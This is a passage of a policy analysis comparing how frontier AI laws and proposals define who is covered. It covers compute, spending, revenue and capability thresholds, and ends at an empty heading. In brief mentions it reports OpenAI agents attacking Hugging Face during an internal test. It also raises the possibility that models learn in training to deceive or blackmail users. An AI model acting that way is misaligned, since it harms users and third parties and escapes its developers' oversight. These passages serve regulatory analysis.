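Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that training compute no longer predicts capability as well as it did. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming, and it improved further when it spent longer on a problem. A training threshold doesn't count inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

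OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training but beat many frontier models at mathematics and code. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would probably not have covered these small models, although skill in programming helps make a model useful for cyberattacks.

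*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates how large the effect could be. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. At the prices used below, this would cut training costs by about $137 million.

The extra reasoning makes each answer cost more, so the saving on training shrinks as more people use the model. If the extra reasoning cost 10 cents per answer, about 1.4 billion answers would use up the whole saving. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would pass that number with two questions each. A developer that used the model only inside the company, on a few thousand difficult problems, would keep nearly all of the saving. The training threshold is therefore most likely to miss models used only inside a company, which outsiders already know least about.

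Legislators cannot easily solve this by reading existing laws more broadly. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) thinks regulators would have to stretch this wording quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable. He thinks compute suited regulators while progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, because these runs were predictable and only a few rich companies could afford them.

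However, Erben and colleagues conclude that a large pre-training run remains a necessary foundation for reasoning. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, though they can improve in one subject with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent for about 2 percent more compute. Earlier models had needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on the same test. Compute is thus a better guide to a model's general ability than to its skill in one dangerous field.

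### What counts as training?

The total also depends on which operations the law counts. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. If a law counted only the learning, the total would be more than 500 times smaller. Language models now learn partly from material that they or other models generate, so their totals also depend on whether the law counts the operations used to generate it.

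Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other disputes:

- A training run often fails and restarts from a saved copy. The developer might have to count the lost work, or count it twice.
- A future model might keep learning after release. All the compute used to run it could then be training compute.
- A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer uses to train a new model below the threshold. The law would have to say whether the new model inherits the old one's status.

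A regulator could answer each of these questions, but American states might answer them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not another.

Erben and colleagues propose a general rule instead of a list. A developer would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count, but the operations used to produce a standard dataset that any developer could reuse would not. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting pre-training alone, while a recital of the AI Act also mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, find that there is still no standard method.

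### How a fixed number drifts

Even if everyone counted the same way, the meaning of a threshold would change over time. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $139 million. The cost changes in proportion to the rental price:

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
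|---|---|---|
| $1 | $7 million | $69 million |
| $2 | $14 million | $139 million |
| $4 | $28 million | $278 million |

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. Critics of SB 1047 expected falling prices to bring many smaller developers under the law, so its sponsors added a condition that training must cost at least $100 million. A run of exactly 10^26 operations on the chip in this example would no longer meet that condition once the chip's price fell below $1.44 an hour.

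Developers also learn to get more capability from the same number of operations. If this algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after three years | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Time until 10^25 is enough |
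|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10^25 | $17 million | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5 million | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 8 × 10^23 | $1 million | 1.4 years |

The true rate is hard to establish. Erben and colleagues consider the necessary experiments too expensive for most researchers and suggest that the authorities pay for some. Estimates for particular advances also vary widely. Heim and Koessler cite findings that improvements after pre-training can match the effect of multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed in 2024 that reasoning was comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. He was describing his own company's method, and all these figures are for one-off gains, not yearly rates. But even a 20-fold gain would equal about 2.7 years of threefold annual improvement.

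Training compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If it kept rising fourfold a year, a developer that used 10^26 operations for its best model today would use 6.4 × 10^27 in three years. A threshold of 10^26 would then cover models trained with as little as 1/64 of the leader's compute. It would also miss new models that were trained with less compute but could do everything today's 10^26 model can.

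In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball had made the related point that developers have a reason to use less compute even if no law applies, because compute costs money. Erben and colleagues point out that developers have so far generally put their savings into larger models instead of cutting their total spending. That has kept compute useful for identifying the leaders, but it doesn't stop a developer further back from cheaply matching earlier frontier models.

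Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability should lower the threshold as efficiency improves, while one that wants to study the most advanced models should raise it as they grow. Erben and colleagues favour raising it, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it twice a year. They also suggest that a regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

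A moving threshold like this would stop covering a model trained with 10^26 operations as soon as someone trained one with more than 10^27. The older model would be as dangerous as before unless society had found defences against it. A regulator might accept this to concentrate on fewer companies, but it should not conclude that the older model is safe because the law no longer covers it.

Updating a number also takes political effort. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold within months, but that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Institute for Law & AI expects compute thresholds to need updating, but adds that governments manage with imperfect numerical cutoffs in every other field.

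### Why not regulate uses?

Use-based rules avoid the need to measure compute. A bank that lets an AI system decide on loans would have the same duties whether the system took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train. The rule could also apply to simple statistical software that is not frontier AI.

HB 1709 shows how much work this can create. It would have required developers, distributors and users other than small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected consumers' access to important services and opportunities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be reasonable for loan applications or insurance claims. But the bill defined a "decision" so broadly that it included minor steps before the final one. An employer might have needed one impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm would decide who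 saw the advertisement, and another to ask a chatbot for help writing the job description.

The employer would also have to answer technical questions about a system it had not built. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that some companies would give up on AI and that others would let only senior managers decide how to use it. They cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that economies benefit most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it.

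This is a good objection to HB 1709, but a narrower bill could avoid much of it, for instance by covering only the final decision on a loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to avoid because it applies to any use-based rule. During training, before it has any users, a model may learn to deceive people. Its users will usually be unable to detect this and may be the victims, so it would make little sense to ask them to assess the risk that, for example, the model will blackmail them.

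### Risks that belong to a company

Other dangers do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that fails to protect a valuable training method, which a foreign government steals and uses to build its own systems. A developer might also hire somebody who sabotages its safety controls, or quietly abolish the committee meant to supervise them. A rule about the properties of models would address none of these dangers.

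Models can also become more dangerous in combination. Suppose one model can carry out long tasks on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker one has that knowledge but cannot act on it. Testing each one separately might reveal little danger, but a thief who obtained both could connect them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, so OpenAI's methods of isolating and monitoring them mattered as well as their individual abilities.

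Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly, so American regulators supervise the bank as a whole. They approve medicines one at a time, because a manufacturer rarely makes a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. An AI developer is more like a bank, because it can change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards every day.

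Rules that apply to the company also avoid arguments about when a changed model becomes a new one. A law that requires a report with every "new model" must specify whether a small update or a combination of two old models counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of their systems, with additional reports before major decisions.

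These arguments support company-wide duties more strongly than a company-based trigger. A law could use one model's training compute to identify a developer and then regulate everything the developer does, including its security and its treatment of staff. California's SB 53 already does this in part, since it requires large developers to assess risks from models they use only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step, although the difficulties of measuring compute would remain.

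### Spending or revenue?

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a purely company-based trigger. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one. The research must aim at models that learn from large, diverse datasets and can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

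At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for 7.2 × 10^26 operations. A company could therefore use well over 10^26 operations to train a model and still spend too little to be covered. The next table applies each of the two tests, and California's revenue threshold of $500 million, to three imaginary companies.

| Company | More than 10^26 operations | More than $1 billion in AI research | More than $500 million in revenue |
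|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, spends $600 million on research and earns $100 million | Yes | No | No |
| A laboratory spends $1.5 billion on many models, each below 5 × 10^25 operations, and earns $200 million | No | Yes | No |
| A retailer spends $50 million on adapting AI models and earns $20 billion | No | No | Yes |

Revenue is a rough measure of how many people depend on a company and of what it can afford. A model that many people depend on can pose risks even if its abilities are ordinary. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives the example of bias, which becomes a risk to society when a model is widely used. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a security flaw in a system with hundreds of millions of users could disrupt many businesses.

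But a company's revenue may not show how widely its models are used or what AI it develops. People who download a free model may add nothing to its developer's revenue, and the retailer's $20 billion comes from selling other things. Revenue also tends to come later than development, so a $500 million revenue threshold would have missed Anthropic in 2024, when it was already developing frontier models.

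Spending is a better sign that a company is trying to build such models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to change more slowly than the technology. A spending threshold also spares start-ups with little money. However, accountants would still have to decide which salaries and chips belong to the covered research, so disputes over what to count as spending would replace some of those over how to count operations. A company that makes its own chips might also get more training for $1 billion than one that rents them.

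Gains in algorithmic efficiency affect spending thresholds too. If efficiency improves threefold a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. The leaders will probably remain above the threshold because they reinvest their savings, but companies behind the frontier could reach today's capabilities without approaching it. Higher spending also doesn't necessarily make a company more dangerous, since a developer could cross the threshold by hiring hundreds of people to make its models safer.

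### Splitting a company to avoid the law

A developer could evade a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. For example, one with a research budget of $1.5 billion could set up two subsidiaries that each spend $750 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that judges and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking law has tests for whether the same people control several companies. Labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner. With a similar test, the AI law would add the two budgets together and cover the developer.

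They also expect evasion to be easy to notice, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier. This is convincing for subsidiaries created just to avoid the law, but less so for partnerships between companies that have ordinary business reasons to stay separate, such as Microsoft and OpenAI. If two such partners each spent $750 million on the same project, a law based only on common control might cover neither. Legislators could also count jointly funded research, but they would then have to decide how close a partnership must be to qualify.

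### Capability triggers

Regulating developers whose models can do dangerous things might seem simpler. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already require stronger security and controls once a model reaches a certain capability. A law based on capability would not have missed o1-mini merely because the model was small, and a more efficient training method would not weaken the law.

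A law triggered by a model's capability works only if someone tests for that capability. Suppose untested models are exempt, the legal duties cost $20 million a year, and a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a test would show its model is covered. Testing then has an expected regulatory cost of 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million a year, on top of the price of the test. The developer has a reason to refuse even a free test, unless the knowledge is worth more than $6 million to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

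Researchers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. The answers are least certain during training, when some of these abilities may first appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to produce better evidence on these questions, which a law cannot do if it applies only after the questions are settled. They would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous behaviour, if legislators drafted it cautiously.

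Heim and Koessler would use a simpler trigger, training compute, to determine who must test their models, and the results would help determine which safeguards they need. A developer could no longer escape the law by not finding out what its model can do, though it might still choose easy tests if nobody checked them. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, so the law can cover an unusually capable small model.

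In their work on audits, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as any system at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This relative definition adjusts automatically as technology improves, but a model that specialises in one dangerous field might do badly on the broad tests and fall outside it. They suggest that legislators could add separate thresholds for particular risks. Regulators with technical knowledge could also quickly exempt developers that a threshold had caught unnecessarily. That would reduce the burden of a low threshold, but it would give officials some of the discretion over individual companies that a general rule was supposed to limit.

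## Which size thresholds appear in enacted and proposed laws?

The earliest American and European rules for frontier AI measured size by training compute alone. Since 2024, American legislators have added revenue or spending thresholds, and their bills now differ more in these than in their compute thresholds. A dash in the table marks a detail that the definitions or press accounts do not give.

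| Instrument | Status | Compute test (operations) | Money test | How the tests combine | Affiliates | Look-back period | Who may change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Compute alone | No money to add up | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Training compute worth over $100 million | Both | Cost of one model only | None | A state agency, for compute only |
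| EU AI Act (2024) | In force | 10^25 | None | Rebuttable presumption, plus designation of other models | No money to add up | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Compute for the lower tier, both for the upper | Counted | Preceding calendar year | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California | Counted | Preceding calendar year | Legislature |
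| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Enacted | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Largely as in California | Counted | Preceding calendar year | Legislature |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft, since split up | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue, or $500 million for the upper tier | Both, in each tier | Counted | Preceding calendar year | – |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | In House committee | 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; top tier $5 billion and $10 billion | Compute for the lowest tier, all three for the others | Counted | Preceding 36 months, checked monthly | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
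| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July 2026) | In House committee | None | Training compute worth over $100 million; at least $500 million earned from the system | Both | – | Preceding year, for revenue | – |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Unpublished in mid-September | "Most advanced capabilities", no number | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Company proposal | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research | Compute and either money test | Not addressed | One year | A government agency reviews them yearly |

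### From compute alone to compute plus money

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had the simplest test. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the federal government about the training, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also covered owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which a run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days. The Secretary of Commerce could replace these provisional thresholds. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had issued final rules.

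The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, but allows exceptions. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will do so. The Commission then presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk, unless the developer's evidence convinces the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results, training data or reach, for example if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

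Under the EU AI Act, developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough lower limit for this group. A company's tier does not depend on its revenue. Critics question whether 10^25 operations is still a sensible threshold for systemic risk.

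California's vetoed SB 1047 was the first bill in the table to set thresholds for both compute and training cost. The cost threshold was $100 million, calculated at the market price of cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model would have had separate thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

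The cost test in SB 1047 still applied to the model, so a rich company and a poor one that trained identical models would have had the same duties. A year later, SB 53 instead applied its financial test to the company, and only for the upper tier.

New York also moved from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold, but within a single law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The earlier version could have covered a developer that spends heavily before it sells anything, but the later version's upper tier cannot.

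### A common template for the states

The definitions in California, New York and Illinois are now similar enough that the federal draft of early June could largely copy them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In all three states, the main duties are to publish a safety framework, report on new models and report safety incidents. Illinois's bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when the federal draft appeared, but by September *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

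Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Utah's HB 286 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

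This similarity weakens one common complaint about state regulation. At the event Keith describes, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned that states could define AI products differently and leave companies unsure of their duties. So far, a developer that knows whether it counts as "large" in California can be fairly confident that its status is the same in New York and Illinois.

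### The June 2026 federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 June 2026. The draft sets a revenue threshold for both of its tiers. A company enters the lower tier, as a frontier developer, only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in combined revenue with its affiliates in the previous calendar year. The upper tier begins above $500 million.

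A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer, regardless of how much it spent or how capable its models were. In California, it would at least have to publish model reports and report incidents.

The draft was 269 pages long and also covered schools, fraud and cybersecurity. Saxena reports that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its authors divided most of it into 11 bills. They put the rules for frontier developers in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with new thresholds.

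### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets thresholds for its two upper tiers based on totals for the preceding 36 months. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the same dollar figures. The annual averages are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending for the "large" tier, and about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion for the "very large" tier.

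| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Model reports, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A public risk framework, a yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of internal risks |
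| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The lowest tier covers every frontier developer, even a laboratory without revenue, because it is defined only by training compute. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer that passes 10^26 operations only because of post-training is covered.

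Each covered developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. Publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification. If a developer reasonably believes a critical safety incident has occurred, such as the theft of weights or loss of control of a model, it has 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

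The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power, the strongest in the bill, applies to all three tiers, so a developer too small for the audit rules could still receive an order to stop training. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, though the Secretary can renew a final order after making a new finding. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

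A large frontier developer would also have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework within 180 days of enactment. Once a year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check whether it had followed its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the audit.

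The company must also register with the Under Secretary, pay a fee and identify its main owners. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. By default, every three months it must send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

**Very large frontier developers.** The yearly audit tests whether a company keeps its promises. Developers in the top tier must also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comparison is difficult because there is no agreed way to measure either quantity.

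The organisation reports at least every six months and has access to unredacted records, staff and systems. After each report, the developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the organisation has seven days to give its opinion of the plan. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The June draft would have required such audits at a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act reserves audits, the most expensive form of oversight, for far bigger companies, but it applies the framework duty to some much smaller ones.

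*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the June draft's whistleblower protections covered the whole industry, but the FRONTIER Act, which was split from that draft, contains none. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill in another committee.

### Monthly checks and affiliates

California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer's tier can change only in January. The FRONTIER Act recalculates the 36-month totals on the first day of every month. If a new company with enough revenue to qualify spends $30 million a month on AI, its total is $990 million after 33 months and $1.02 billion after 34, so it becomes a large developer at the start of the next month. It must then publish a framework within 90 days or within a year of the bill's enactment, whichever is later.

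A long window also means that companies take longer to leave a tier. A company that spent $1.2 billion in one year and almost nothing afterwards would stay above $1 billion until enough of that year's spending was more than 36 months old. Under an annual test, it would leave after one year of low spending.

The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of affiliates but, like the June draft, defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary". California's definition also covers direct control. Under a literal reading of the Act, a parent company that owned a laboratory directly would not be its affiliate, but a grandparent company would be. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might interpret it more sensibly, but the sponsors could fix it with one word.

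The compute definition is also unclear about fine-tuning. If a start-up fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model, the wording could attribute the original training run to the start-up as well, and a few thousand dollars of extra training might then make it a frontier developer. SB 1047 avoided this with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but the FRONTIER Act has none.

### "And" or "or"

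The FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both of its financial tests, while Anthropic's proposal requires it to meet only one of two. Requiring both makes a tier narrower. The next table shows how these proposals and California's law would treat three hypothetical companies. Each company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has no affiliates, and its annual figures have not changed for three years.

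| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory spends $2 billion a year on AI research and earns $10 million | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
| A retailer spends $200 million a year on AI and earns $20 billion, none of it from AI | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| A start-up spends $500 million a year on AI research and earns $300 million, all of it from AI | Lower tier | Large | Not covered |

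Because the FRONTIER Act joins its spending and revenue tests with "and", the laboratory is not a large developer. Over 36 months it has spent $6 billion, six times the required amount, but earned only $30 million. An extra $7 million a year in revenue would take it past the $50 million threshold, and the framework, audit and registration duties would then apply, even though its research would be no more dangerous. If the Act used "or", the laboratory would already count as a large developer, but so would the retailer, which has ample revenue and does little AI research.

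The sponsors could have dropped the revenue requirement, since $50 million over three years is a small sum for any developer that can spend $1 billion. The requirement mainly exempts laboratories that have not yet sold much. These laboratories may be harmless because few people use their models, or they may be keeping their best models for internal use.

### Total or AI-derived revenue

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count all of a company's revenue, which is easy to find in its accounts. Anthropic would count only revenue derived from AI, which would exclude a large retailer that earns little from AI but is harder to calculate. If a search engine displays an AI-written answer beside an advertisement, someone has to decide how much of the advertiser's payment comes from AI. A diversified company could lower its reported AI revenue by attributing more of that income to search.

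The FRONTIER Act avoids that calculation for revenue by using AI spending to exclude the retailer, but it then has to define AI spending. The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A company therefore could not get below $1 billion by spreading the cost of a data centre over many years in its books. The definition isn't limited to foundation models, so research on self-driving cars would also count.

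The AI Kill Switch Act uses the narrowest kind of revenue, counting only what an operator earns from the system in question. The bill, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of dangerous systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

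That test could miss a newly released system if regulators count each model as a separate system, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year. This would not happen if they counted ChatGPT as a whole as one system. In either case, the bill does not cover models that a company keeps to itself. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

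The bill's cost test is in effect a compute test whose threshold changes with the price of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If computing gets cheaper, developers could train larger models without being covered.

### Fixed or adjustable numbers

Only California's legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53. The European Commission can itself raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them.

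This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary is supposed to set thresholds that include the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the Under Secretary would have to cut the compute threshold to a ninth of its level after two years, the maximum time between reviews, to keep covering models with the same capabilities. Because the bill forbids any reduction, only Congress could lower the threshold.

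Cheaper chips and inflation will create the opposite problem by bringing more companies over fixed thresholds. A power to raise the thresholds deals with that well. The sponsors seem to have worried more about burdening too many developers than about missing a dangerous one. Letting an official lower a threshold calls for caution because it would impose duties on companies that Congress had left out. A compromise would allow reductions but require either congressional approval or a long notice period for developers. Increases already need 180 days' notice.

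A bill under discussion in the US Senate may define its scope by capability, without a numerical threshold. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. That list is easy to agree on today, but a fourth company would need to know how officials would identify the "most advanced" capabilities.

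### Anthropic's changing proposals

In July 2025, Anthropic published a plan for transparency rules, with example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. It described these as ideas for discussion and invited start-ups to comment. Two months later, it endorsed SB 53, which set the revenue threshold for its upper tier at $500 million.

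Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, adopts the higher revenue figure but counts only revenue from AI. It keeps $1 billion in annual research spending as an alternative and adds a requirement that the company develop models using more than 10^25 operations. Both dollar thresholds are annual, so the spending threshold is three times as high as the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over 36 months. Unlike SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the framework has no lower tier. A company that meets neither the revenue nor the spending threshold has no duties under it, even if it trains a model with 10^27 operations.

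The compute threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the usual American figure. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $14 million, so almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on developing large models will have passed the threshold. It mainly excludes companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models, such as a software firm that resells access to Claude. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may need less compute in future and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

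The duties would be heavier than California's. Covered developers would have to publish risk reports every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator. An agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year. By November 2026, Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's scope using the thresholds from the June framework.

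### How preemption changes the scope

Size thresholds matter more when Congress preempts state law on a subject, because smaller developers may have no duties at all if the federal law covers only large ones. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall. A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed the preemption.

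The FRONTIER Act's version covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the clause targets.

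The bill's duties begin above 10^26 operations, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. If Illinois required developers of models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to report stolen weights, the clause would block that rule because it covers incidents involving any "AI model". The federal duty to report would not apply to those developers either, because their models fall below the threshold.

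It is less clear whether the bill preempts state transparency and audit rules for smaller models. The preemption clause mentions "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. A state could argue that smaller models cannot pose catastrophic risks under this definition, so it is free to regulate them. Congress could settle the question by limiting preemption to developers that have duties under the federal law.

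The bill sets no later date for preemption, so preemption would start on enactment, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. During that time, states could not enforce their own framework rules, and the federal ones would not yet apply.

OpenAI has supported a similar exchange, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the state laws as a national standard and then preempt the states. Anthropic set a stricter condition in its June framework. It opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the best measures it recommends, and even then would limit preemption to the functions that Congress takes over. Its draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting,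 the same three areas as in the FRONTIER Act.

### The bill after the November elections

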